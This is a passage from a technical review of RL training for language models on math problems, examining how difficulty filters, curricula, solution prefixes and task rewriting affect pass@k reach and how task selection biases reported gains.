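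They call this overtraining and trace it to the shape of pass@k. A problem with one success in eight has a measured pass rate of 0.125. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵,

which leaves almost no room for improvement. Training on the problem can still raise pass@1 considerably, but it can't raise pass@256. Only problems with no successes in eight attempts have a measured pass rate that leaves room for pass@256 to grow.

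With more attempts and no further training, a model could solve many of the problems it fails eight times in a row. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will still fail all of its first eight attempts 87% of the time.

To test the argument, they trained a separate model for each of four success counts (0, 1, 4 and 8), updating its weights only on groups with that count. On two difficult tests, only the model trained on groups with no successes had a higher pass@256 than the starting model. Training on groups with more successes tended to lower pass@256 more.

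This experiment would be impossible with ordinary GRPO, because the model learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead use rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group's average, as Xiong and colleagues did with Reinforce. Training on a group of eight wrong answers then makes those answers less likely.

The design changes the direction of the updates as well as the difficulty of the problems. Every update pushes the model away from an answer when a group has no successes, and towards one when it has eight. Pushing a model away from common answers tends to spread its attempts over more possibilities, which helps when it has 256 tries. The rise in pass@256 could come from this spreading and have little to do with which problems the model trained on.

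Two other results make that explanation plausible. Yao and colleagues found that a version of GRPO that learns only from the below-average rollouts in each group largely preserved the variety of the starting model's answers, even though it ignores all-wrong groups. Chen and colleagues also ran a plain version of Reinforce that learns from every group, including all-wrong ones, but this was not enough to preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Its pass@256 on the MATH test problems was 92.0%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 96.2% for the starting model.

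Chen and colleagues also tried several ways to limit the losses. The table starts from a method that learns from every group but gives correct answers only 30% of the usual weight. The last row shows their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives two thirds of its weight to groups with no successes and ignores groups with four or more successes.

| Training method | OlympiadBench pass@1 (%) | OlympiadBench pass@256 (%) | MinervaMath pass@1 (%) | MinervaMath pass@256 (%) |
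|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| All groups, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| All groups, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Groups with 0 to 5 successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Dropping the groups that the model mostly solves recovered much of the lost reach, as did stopping training early without any selection. All the methods that preserved reach gave up some single-attempt accuracy. The new method matched the starting model's reach on these two tests but did not clearly extend it. Its 0.2-point gain on MinervaMath amounts to less than one of the 272 problems. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between the rows mean little.

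They also counted how many problems the model gained and lost the ability to solve during standard training. The starting model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the 976 problems in three tests. After training, the model solved 38 of these at least once, but it failed every attempt at 152 problems that the starting model had solved. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal, so chance does not explain the overall loss.

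The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes, the level at which chance is an unlikely explanation for a single problem. With 265 problems to check, a few such cases are not conclusive. By contrast, 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training. After the second pass, the model had gained 70 problems, but again only 3 had five or more successes.

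### Hard problems and the forgetting of easy ones

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the researchers behind the interference study, compares training on hard and easy problems under ordinary GRPO. The researchers began with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control exactly which digits were hard for it. They first showed it some digits much more often than others, then trained it with GRPO. Training on the common digits reduced its pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k for a while, but then errors on the common digits grew and pass@k fell. Pass@k did not shrink in a network that started from random weights, because it had no earlier learning to forget.

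With language models, they sorted the MATH training problems by difficulty and trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts for 512 updates. They then compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all the problems with one trained only on hard ones. The table gives pass@128 in per cent.

| Training problems | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Qwen, Minerva | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, OlympiadBench | Llama, Minerva | Llama, MATH-500 |
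|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 | – | – | – |

Nguyen and colleagues found that training on only hard problems led to a higher pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) than training on all problems in every comparison. Compared with the starting model, training on hard problems raised pass@128 by about one point or less on two of three tests for Qwen, and lowered it on two of three for Llama. They did not repeat the runs, so the small gains over the starting model could be chance.

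When Qwen was trained further on hard problems, from 512 to 2,048 updates, its overall pass@128 declined but kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. The decline came from problems the model could already solve, and its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell too. The same training would therefore lower pass@128 on a test made up mostly of problems the model could already solve, and raise it on a test of problems it could not. This may explain some of the disagreement between ProRL and the studies that found only losses.

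They attribute the slow progress on hard problems to how little reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features. They approximated several trained models by a straight-line extrapolation from the starting model's weights. The approximation's predictions diverged from the real model's by 0.04 to 0.13 for models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 or more for models trained on written solutions. A model that stays so close to its starting point will mostly reuse features it already has, and those may not suit the hardest problems.

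Before sorting the problems by difficulty, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on the whole collection and removed every problem that the trained model never solved in 64 attempts. The study therefore compares hard solvable problems with easy solvable ones. It suggests that a developer can preserve a model's reach by choosing harder problems from among the solvable ones, but it doesn't show whether the removed problems would have added anything.

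### Changing only the difficulty of the training problems

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came closer to varying task selection alone. They invented an arithmetic of 11 numbers with unfamiliar names so that a model could not rely on what it had learned from ordinary mathematics. In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of operations to a given number, while in inversion problems it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

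Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from written solutions to solve problems of two to five steps. Some learned only to work forward through the operations, some only to work backward from the end, and some were trained on both methods. Reinforcement learning then started from these copies, either on more problems of two to five steps or on problems of six to nine. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems of six to nine steps.

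| Reinforcement learning on | Backward only, inversion | Backward only, evaluation | Forward only, inversion | Forward only, evaluation | Both methods, inversion | Both methods, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 64.3 |
| 2–5 steps | 25.6 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 91.7 | 32.2 | 91.5 |
| 6–9 steps | 96.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

For the model that knew only the backward method, training on longer problems raised accuracy on inversion from 39% to 96%, and training on short ones lowered it. The model already solved nearly all the short inversion problems, so most groups of attempts at them contained no failures to learn from. On the longer problems, a pass rate of 39% would mean that 98% of groups contained both successes and failures.

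Models that had seen both methods learned to use the forward one for evaluation and the backward one for inversion. Liu's proof excludes this kind of matching, which let the models improve on both types of problem at once. Models that had seen only one method never discovered the other. In a further experiment that required chaining several problems together, models already had the skills for each part but improved only if the written solutions had included some chained problems.

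A pass rate can also overstate what a model can solve, as it does in the columns where nothing improved. With 11 possible answers, random guessing succeeds 9.1% of the time, and the models without a suitable method scored between 9% and 12%. Their few successes were probably mostly guesses, and rewarding them did not teach the models a method for solving these problems. A filter that requires one success in eight attempts would keep about half of the problems a model can only guess at, and pass@256 would count nearly all of them as solvable.

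Both training sets contained many problems that the models could sometimes solve, so this experiment provides little evidence about tasks with a true pass rate of zero. It does show that a model trained only on tasks it has already mastered may fail to improve on longer versions of them. But the models had too few methods because of the written solutions they had learned from earlier, and changing the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems did not fix this.

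### Whether filtering causes the limit

A direct test would train the same starting model twice with the same algorithm and budget, once on the full task pool and once without the tasks it never solves. It would then compare the two models' pass@k at large k on tasks the filter had not selected. None of these studies did this. Chen and colleagues tested removing groups with many successes, and training on all-wrong groups alone, but they did not test removing only the all-wrong groups.

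The range of problems a model can solve can shrink even when its training tasks aren't filtered for solvability. Kim and colleagues trained on the full MATH collection and still found almost no gain on the hardest questions. But GRPO without a penalty term gets no training signal from tasks whose rollouts all fail, so an unfiltered GRPO run has much of the effect of a filter.

A filter applied before such a run can therefore restrict learning only by removing tasks that would have produced a success at some point. This may happen because the filter used too few attempts, or because the model would have learned to solve the task later. For example, a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 256 has a 3% chance of producing a success in a single group of eight attempts, but about a 47% chance of producing at least one over 20 passes. A developer who removes it after eight failures loses the chance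 to train on those successes, including any that training on other tasks would have made more likely.

Yang's experiments give a rough idea of how much those chances matter. Yang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in four GRPO runs, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 rollouts. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, so training can use more of the hard tasks. Yang then tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest ones. All four trained models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The run with 16 rollouts per group did no better than the run with 4. A fifth model, trained on written solutions instead, solved 24 more problems than the starting model at 4,096 attempts.

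Including more rare successes did not stop the loss of reach in these runs, but the runs lasted only 100 updates, perhaps too few for hard tasks to become solvable. The upper and lower limits of a difficulty band may also have opposite effects on reach. Removing tasks that the model nearly always solves seems to protect its reach, because those tasks drive much of the overtraining. Removing tasks it has not yet solved can only take away opportunities to learn, although under GRPO the model would have missed many of them anyway unless the developer also gave it some other way to learn from failure.

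## Ways to learn from tasks the model never solves

What a feasibility filter costs depends on what the model could have learned from the tasks it removed. Ordinary GRPO cannot measure this, because a group of failed rollouts teaches the model nothing. Researchers have tried four ways around the problem:

- They return to the task later in training, when the model may have improved.
- They train the model on easier related tasks.
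- They start the model partway through a correct solution, then shorten that help.
- They rewrite the task in an easier form.

If a model benefits from training on tasks it used to fail every time, filtering out those tasks would have discarded useful training tasks. But most methods for learning from them also give the model extra information, such as part of a solution, and the benefit may come from that information instead.

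The methods draw on curriculum learning, the practice of choosing or ordering training examples by difficulty. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) traces it to *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009). In 2018 Salimans and Chen used a reverse curriculum to train a program to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. The program started near the end of the demonstration, and they moved its starting point earlier as it improved. Xi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2024.

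Unlike a permanent filter, a curriculum lets the model try a hard task again. But as Zhu and Han point out, reordering the tasks doesn't help when every rollout in a group still fails.

### Returning to failed tasks later

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, returned some failed tasks to the training data when they trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the mathematics stage, the model attempted each problem eight times. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed the problems it had always solved or always failed. They then put each removed hard problem back with a probability of 10%, in case the model had since learned to solve it, and each easy one with a probability of 1%, in case the model had forgotten how. About 90% of the training samples then gave a useful signal.

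Many removed problems would not have returned in a run of this length. The set had about 14,000 problems, and the smaller model trained for roughly 300 to 600 updates of 128 problems each, or about three to five passes. If the developers draw again after every pass, a problem removed after the first pass has a 34% chance of returning within the next four passes. The smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME rose by 6.7 points during this stage, but the developers also changed the length limit and other settings, so the rise does not show how much readmission contributed.

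Wang and colleagues also permanently removed every programming problem that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far larger model, failed in all eight attempts.

Zhu and Han measured how often a model would be able to solve a task by the time it was returned to training. They ran Qwen3-1.7B 64 times on each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 147 of them. They then trained it on all 2,000 with GRPO and no other help. Average pass@8 on the 147 problems rose from 2% to about 24% within 400 updates, then stopped rising, although training continued to 1,200. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, also saw unsolved problems become solvable without outside help, often abruptly. Returning discarded tasks to training can therefore recover some of them, but in Zhu and Han's run the model would still have failed about three quarters.

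### Training on easier related tasks

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that their starting model never solved. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running outwards from a central node, and must find the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one branch. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. A computer can generate such graphs in any size, and solving them takes no outside knowledge.

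They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the hard graphs alone, using a variant of GRPO and three methods meant to work better when success is rare. VinePPO and Progress Rewards give dense rewards, scoring the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the final answer. The third method rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, which encourages it to vary its answers. The model scored zero on the hard graphs with all four methods, but the same methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which it already solved about 20% of the time.

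The dense rewards failed because they were not dense in practice. VinePPO scores a step by comparing how often continuations succeed from just before it and just after it. If all the continuations fail, the step's score is zero. Progress Rewards can use a different model for the continuations, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two models that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then received a nonzero score, but the trained model still solved nothing and often repeated the same characters until it reached its output limit. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different from the model being trained.

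Changing the data worked, with no change to the algorithm. They mixed the hard graphs with equal numbers of easier ones:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn to solve the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| All three easier kinds | Yes |

The model's written reasoning suggests why some easier graphs did not help. On graphs with only two branches, it learned to try two and then answer. On graphs with branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list without backtracking. Graphs with five branches of five nodes required the same search as the hard ones. Since developers can seldom tell in advance which easy tasks require the same skills as the hard ones, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including tasks of every available difficulty.

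The two helper models also give a rough idea of how much training on the hard graphs helped. One model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved 65% of the hard graphs. The other trained on an equal mixture of those and the hard graphs and solved 85%. A filter that removed every hard graph would therefore have kept most of the gain, while including them added about 20 points. Prakash and Buvanesh did not design these runs to test filtering, so the difference is only suggestive.

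Adding easier tasks did not help in a similar experiment on mathematics. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model began to solve hard problems sooner but ended up solving fewer of them. Mixing in problems it solved 60% of the time gave an even worse result. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training on tasks that already earn rewards hinders learning on those that don't. Interference may not have affected the graph tasks because one search procedure solves graphs of every size, whereas two competition problems may have very little in common.

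*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates easier tasks from hard ones. A strong model solves a hard problem and splits it into simpler problems, then splits those again. It writes new versions of the simplest ones and combines them, level by level, into new problems that need the same kinds of reasoning as the original. Lu and colleagues kept a new problem only if the model they were training, gpt-oss-120b, solved it in one to seven of eight attempts.

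Before training on the new problems, the model had failed all eight attempts at each of about 1,250 original problems. After training, it solved 25.0% of them at least once in eight attempts. But the untrained model solved 9.5% when it tried again, so more than a third of the apparent recovery needed no training.

### Starting partway through a correct solution

A developer can also give the model the problem and the opening of a correct solution, called a prefix. The model writes the rest, the verifier grades the final answer, and the algorithm updates the model only on the words the model wrote. The developer then shortens the prefix until the model must solve the whole problem alone.

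Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model has a one-in-four chance of getting each step right. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Given the first nine steps as a prefix, it succeeds one time in four, and GRPO can teach it the last step. Once it has learned that step, it can start after step eight and again succeed about one time in four. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reuse your FLOPs* that, in the worst case, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution in ordinary reinforcement learning, but only polynomially with prefixes.

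To get prefixes, Setlur and colleagues sampled the starting model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on each hard problem until it produced one correct solution. This takes 1,000 attempts on average if the pass rate is one in 1,000. They cut several prefixes from each solution and trained the model on the problems both with and without them. Accuracy usually changed little until the prefix contained the key idea, and then it jumped.

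They compared this with training the model to imitate the same correct solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. The prefix method reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems, without prefixes, was more than 45 percentage points higher, and it scored 12 points higher on the 2025 AIME.

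No stronger model supplied these solutions, so the experiment is good evidence that problems a filter would discard can be worth training on. The problems had almost no successes even in 512 attempts, and a filter based on 8 or 64 attempts would have removed nearly all of them. However, the method needs at least one success per problem, so it can't help with a problem whose true pass rate is zero.

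Zhu and Han used a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved. The teacher solved 136 of them, and they kept the 128 shortest solutions. They then gave Qwen3-1.7B some or all of the teacher's steps as a hint, and it generated its own complete solution. With no hint, its pass@8 on the 147 problems was 2.2%. It rose to 34.0% with a quarter of the steps and 85.4% with all of them.

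For each problem, the training method keeps a maximum number of solution steps it may reveal, starting with the whole solution. On each visit to the problem, it reveals a random number of steps, from none up to the maximum. If at least half of the eight rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new maximum, which never increases. By the end of training, the model received no hint on about 60% of visits. The table compares this method with three alternatives, and its last column gives pass@256 on 90 AIME problems.

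| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average pass@1 on nine tests (%) | Pass@1 on 22 unseen problems it had never solved (%) | AIME pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 0.6 | 57.8 |
| GRPO on all 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3 | 23.9 | 60.0 |
| Imitating the teacher on the 128 problems | 39.8 | 13.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on the 128 problems, with shrinking hints | 47.3 | 31.8 | 70.0 |

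Training on the 128 problems with hints beat training on all 2,000 without them. It also did better on average with a smaller model of 0.6 billion parameters, scoring 34.0% against 31.3%. On 200 unseen problems from the same source as the training set, the two methods were about equal. The rise in pass@256 is more striking, because ordinary reinforcement learning often leaves the range of problems a model can solve unchanged or narrows it. The rise amounts to nine more AIME problems solved than with GRPO, although some of these may be lucky guesses.

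How quickly the help shrinks seems to matter. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) used a program that measured the model's success rate every ten updates and lengthened or shortened the prefixes to keep that rate near 50%. Harder problems got slightly longer prefixes, and in the last fifth of training the program reduced them all to zero length. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.2% accuracy on 1,000 unseen problems with this method, compared with 36.2% with prefixes of fixed lengths.

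The starting model failed some of Beliaev's training problems in all 16 attempts. After training, it solved about 17% of these in a single attempt with no prefix. It may have remembered some of the answers because it had trained on these problems, but that cannot explain its gain on unseen problems.

### Rewriting the task

In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) turned hard mathematics problems into easier ones with the same answer. Each problem starts with four possible answers to choose from. When at least half of the model's rollouts succeed, the problem moves on to ten choices, then to a partly hidden answer such as "1_ _" for 101, and finally to its original form. The model always has to write out the answer, not the letter of a choice.

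Filtering began with 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 64 times in a row. Many were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had wrong stored answers. Keeping only the problems for which the most common of three answers from GPT-5.4 agreed with the stored one left 958. Some of the discarded problems were probably sound but too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, a developer who brings back never-solved tasks will bring back many broken ones with them.

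Before building the full method, Chen and colleagues tested each format alone. They collected correct solutions to the easier versions, trained a model to imitate them, and tested it on the original problems. Accuracy rose from zero to 11.1% with four-choice versions, 15.5% with ten-choice versions and 18.9% with partly hidden answers. Because the model had practised the same problems in another form, it may have remembered some of the answers.

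The full method raised accuracy on BigMath-Hard, a set of problems with no successes in 64 attempts, from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for Llama. Training with GRPO on the unmodified hard problems reached 6.4% for Qwen and 0% for Llama, and it lowered both models' average scores across six tests. Training on the rewritten problems raised those averages from 35.9% to 40.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 17.7% for Llama.

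Rewriting a problem adds less information than a teacher's solution does. The choices and visible digits give information only about the final answer, which the verifier already has, and not about how to reach it. The Qwen model wrote the easier versions, so the only outside help was GPT-5.4's check for faulty problems. But rewriting also makes guessing easier. A model that picks at random among four choices has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, and GRPO will reward the reasoning that came before the lucky guess.

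### How much of the gain comes from the tasks

Zhu and Han's main comparison varies both the difficulty of the problems and the use of a teacher. One model trained on 128 harder problems with a teacher's hints, while the other trained on 2,000 easier problems without hints. No run in that comparison gave the teacher's hints on 128 problems the model could already sometimes solve. If such a run did as well as the one on harder problems, the gain would come from the hints, not from the never-solved problems.

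Zhu and Han argue that their method does more than copy the teacher, because imitating the same solutions gave much lower scores. But the imitation run took about 15 minutes on two GPUs, while the run with hints took about 90 hours on eight. The comparison shows that copying 128 solutions is not enough to match the method's scores. It does not show how much the teacher's ideas contributed during the longer run.

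The teacher's computation was probably a small part of the total. The run with hints generated about 1.2 million rollouts. Even if each of the teacher's 147 solutions had taken as much computation as a thousand of those rollouts, they would have added only 12%. Finding the never-solved problems took 128,000 attempts, equal to about 10% of the rollouts in that run. Zhu and Han describe their method as 16 times more data-efficient, but that figure is based only on the problems used in training. The developer still needs all 2,000 problems to find the 128, and both models trained for the same number of updates.

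Lu and colleagues compared building new problems from hard ones with filtering the existing problems. Before training, gpt-oss-120b averaged 61.2% on eight mathematics tests. Training on the existing problems that it solved in some but not all of its attempts raised the average to 67.0%, and training on the new problems raised it to 69.8%. Filtering alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 2.8 points required a pool of five strong models to solve, split and write problems, and they did not try to make this process efficient. Training on variations of the hard problems that the same models wrote when asked directly gave 66.8%, no better than filtering.

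Beliaev's experiments come closest to a direct test because one baseline is GRPO with the never-solved problems removed. All the runs in the table had the same training budget, and the scores are for the 1,000 unseen problems.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8 |
| GRPO on all problems | 30.1 |
| GRPO without the never-solved problems | 30.8 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 33.1 |
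| Adaptive prefixes from the model's own correct solutions | 46.2 |
| Adaptive prefixes from reference solutions | 48.2 |

Removing the never-solved problems made no clear difference to ordinary GRPO, given a 95% margin of error of about three points. The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, yet replacing them with correct solutions sampled from the model being trained lowered the score by only two points. Most of the benefit therefore came from using prefixes to control difficulty, and little came from the knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

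Beliaev left the preliminary measurements of difficulty out of the budget. They took roughly 37,000 rollouts, compared with about 123,000 in training. Sampling a rollout takes much less compute than sampling one and updating the model on it, so the measurements would add about 8% to the budget if the rollouts were similar in length. That is too little to explain a gain of 18 points over GRPO.

These results do not show how much the never-solved problems contributed, because the prefixes also changed training on problems the model could already sometimes solve, by bringing their success rates closer to 50%. Running the adaptive method without the never-solved problems would separate the two effects, but Beliaev's comparisons do not include that run.

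## How the filter changes the size of the reported gain

A model's gain is its success rate after training minus its success rate before. Both rates are averages over tasks, so the gain depends on which tasks are included. A feasibility filter selects tasks partly based on the starting model's results, so it can change the reported gain even if the trained model stays the same. It can also make the starting score too low or too high.

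### Gain as an average over a chosen set of tasks

For a set S of N tasks,

gain(S) = (1/N) × Σ (pass rate after training − pass rate before training),

where the sum covers every task in S. Suppose a developer has an unfiltered pool of 1,000 tasks, and training changes the model's true pass rates as follows:

| Tasks | Number | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 300 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
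| Sometimes solved | 500 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Nearly always solved | 200 | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 39 | 55 | 16 |

A developer who keeps only the middle group and measures the gain on it will report 30 points. The same model gains 16 points on the whole pool and 2 points on the never-solved group, which contains the tasks the starting model could not do. All three figures are correct, but they measure gains on different sets of tasks. The 16-point figure is the best guide to the gain on a new task from the same source as the pool, so a customer whose tasks resemble the whole pool would be wrong to expect 30 points.

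The reported gain also depends on the filter's exact limits. If the developer removed only the tasks the model never solved and kept the easy ones, the gain on the remaining 700 would be 22 points.

The gain on the whole pool is the share of tasks kept times the gain on those tasks, plus the share removed times the gain on those. Here that is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 points. To work out the 16 from the 30, a reader needs to know how many tasks the filter removed and how the trained model does on them. Developers could report the number removed and, with little extra work, test the trained model on a random sample of those tasks.

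Leaving out never-solved tasks doesn't always raise the reported gain. Zhu and Han tested Qwen3-1.7B on 200 unseen mathematics problems, including 22 that it had never solved in 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy on all 200 from 47.5% to 68.6%, a gain of 21.1 points, and on the 22 from 0.6% to 23.9%, a gain of 23.3. The gain on the other 178 works out to 20.8 points, so removing the never-solved problems would have lowered the reported gain slightly, though the comparison is rough with only 22 of them. The trained model also gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, from a starting accuracy of 83.5%, and lost 1.1 on a test of graduate-level science questions.

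### How selection distorts the starting score

A pass rate measured over eight attempts depends partly on luck. If a developer selects tasks by their measured rates, some will be kept because the model did unusually well or badly on those attempts. On new attempts, the scores move back towards the true rates, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This happens without any training, but it looks like a gain or a loss if the developer uses the original attempts as the baseline.

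The filter can raise or lower the reported gain, depending on its rule. Suppose a developer keeps tasks with at most four successes in eight attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 70% meets this condition 19% of the time, and its measured pass rate then averages 45%. New attempts by the same model, without any training, would average 70%, an apparent gain of 25 points.

Now suppose the developer keeps tasks with at least one success in eight. A task with a true pass rate of p that survives this filter has an average measured rate of

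p / (1 − (1 − p)^8).

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the filter keeps the task only if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. When the task is kept, its measured success rate in those eight attempts averages about 13%. New attempts would average 2%, an apparent loss of 11 points even if the model hasn't changed. Using the filtering attempts as the baseline can therefore make a real gain look smaller on the hardest tasks the filter keeps.

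The effect over a whole pool of tasks depends on how their true pass rates are distributed. The table assumes that these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the developer makes eight attempts at each task.

| Successes required to keep a task | Share of tasks kept (%) | Average in the original attempts (%) | Average in new attempts (%) | Apparent gain without training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
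| None | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| At most 4 | 56 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 44 | 31 | 35 | 4 |
| 1 to 7 | 78 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| At least 1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | −1 |

Keeping only tasks with one to seven successes does not shift the average in this pool, because the errors on hard and easy tasks cancel out. In a pool of mostly hard tasks, they would not cancel, and the average would fall on new attempts.

Lu and colleagues found a shift like this in real data. When they retested their untrained model on problems it had failed eight times, it solved some of them, which reduced the training gain from 25.0 points to 15.5.

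The same problem arises whenever people select on a noisy score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When one model started from an instruction that already worked well, the reported gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

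Hu and Tang use a standard statistical result to describe the effect. If the true effects of the candidates have variance s² and the measurement noise peculiar to each candidate has variance e², the winner's expected true advantage over the average candidate is its measured advantage multiplied by

s² / (s² + e²).

Hu and Tang did not study task filters, so applying the formula here is an inference, with tasks in place of instructions and attempts in place of questions. For pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is n / (n + 2), where n is the number of attempts per task. With eight attempts the ratio is 0.8, which reproduces the table. Tasks with at most four successes average 25 points below the pool's mean of 50% in the original attempts and 20 points below it in new ones. With 64 attempts the ratio is 0.97, so the average under a similar filter would shift by less than one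 point between the original and new attempts.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, chance inflated the final instruction's score, so the reported gain was usually too high. A task filter instead distorts the starting model's score. The reported gain is too high if the filter favors tasks with low measured pass rates, and too low if it favors tasks with high ones.

When a developer tries several filters and reports only the best test score, that score tends to be too high, a problem Hu and Tang studied. If four filters are equally good and their test scores have independent errors, the best score will be about one standard error too high on average.

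To correct the distorted baseline, researchers can run the starting model again on the selected tasks and ignore the attempts used to select them. Duan did this with separate samples for choosing problems and for estimating their starting pass rates. Eight new attempts at each of 500 tasks take only 4,000 rollouts, and the standard error of the average pass rate is at most 0.8 percentage points. The standard error for a single task can still be as high as 18 points, so the new baseline supports claims only about the set as a whole.

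When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in selection, the average bias disappeared, but a typical estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points because the sample was small.

Measuring a new baseline doesn't change which tasks were selected. A task with a true pass rate of 70% that got through the filter only because the model was unlucky is still in the set, though another run of the filter might exclude it. If the model trained on the selected tasks, it may also have memorised some answers. To measure improvement on similar, unseen tasks, the developer has to filter new tasks the same way and then test both models on new attempts.

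### The INTELLECT-2 comparison

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using computers contributed by people around the world. Before the main run, the team tested a difficulty filter by training a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GRPO on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. The average training reward barely improved on the full collection, but it rose clearly when they kept only problems that the starting model had solved one to four times in eight attempts. They concluded that removing problems that were too easy or too hard was highly important, and used the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rates to filter the data for the main run.

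The filtered and unfiltered reward curves are averages over different problems. Suppose that a fifth of the collection falls within the difficulty band, and that training raises the pass rate on those problems by 20 points in both runs and leaves the others unchanged. Both models would have learned the same amount, but the filtered curve would rise by 20 points and the unfiltered one by 4, which might look flat in a noisy graph.

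The filter may also have helped the model learn. If a fifth of the problems remain and both runs have the same number of updates, the filtered run trains on each remaining problem five times as often. The curves don't show how much of the gain comes from any extra learning and how much comes from averaging over a different set of problems.

Regression to the mean probably explains little of the rise. Training generates new rollouts, so the scores would already have moved back towards the true pass rates by the first point on the curve. It is not entirely clear what the filtered curve averages, though. The text describes a filter applied before training, but the figure's caption calls it online filtering, which would mean discarding groups during the run.

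Jaghouar and colleagues do not report a common held-out test for the two 7-billion-parameter models. They do test the main 32-billion-parameter model against its starting model, QwQ-32B:

| Test | QwQ-32B (%) | INTELLECT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
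| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

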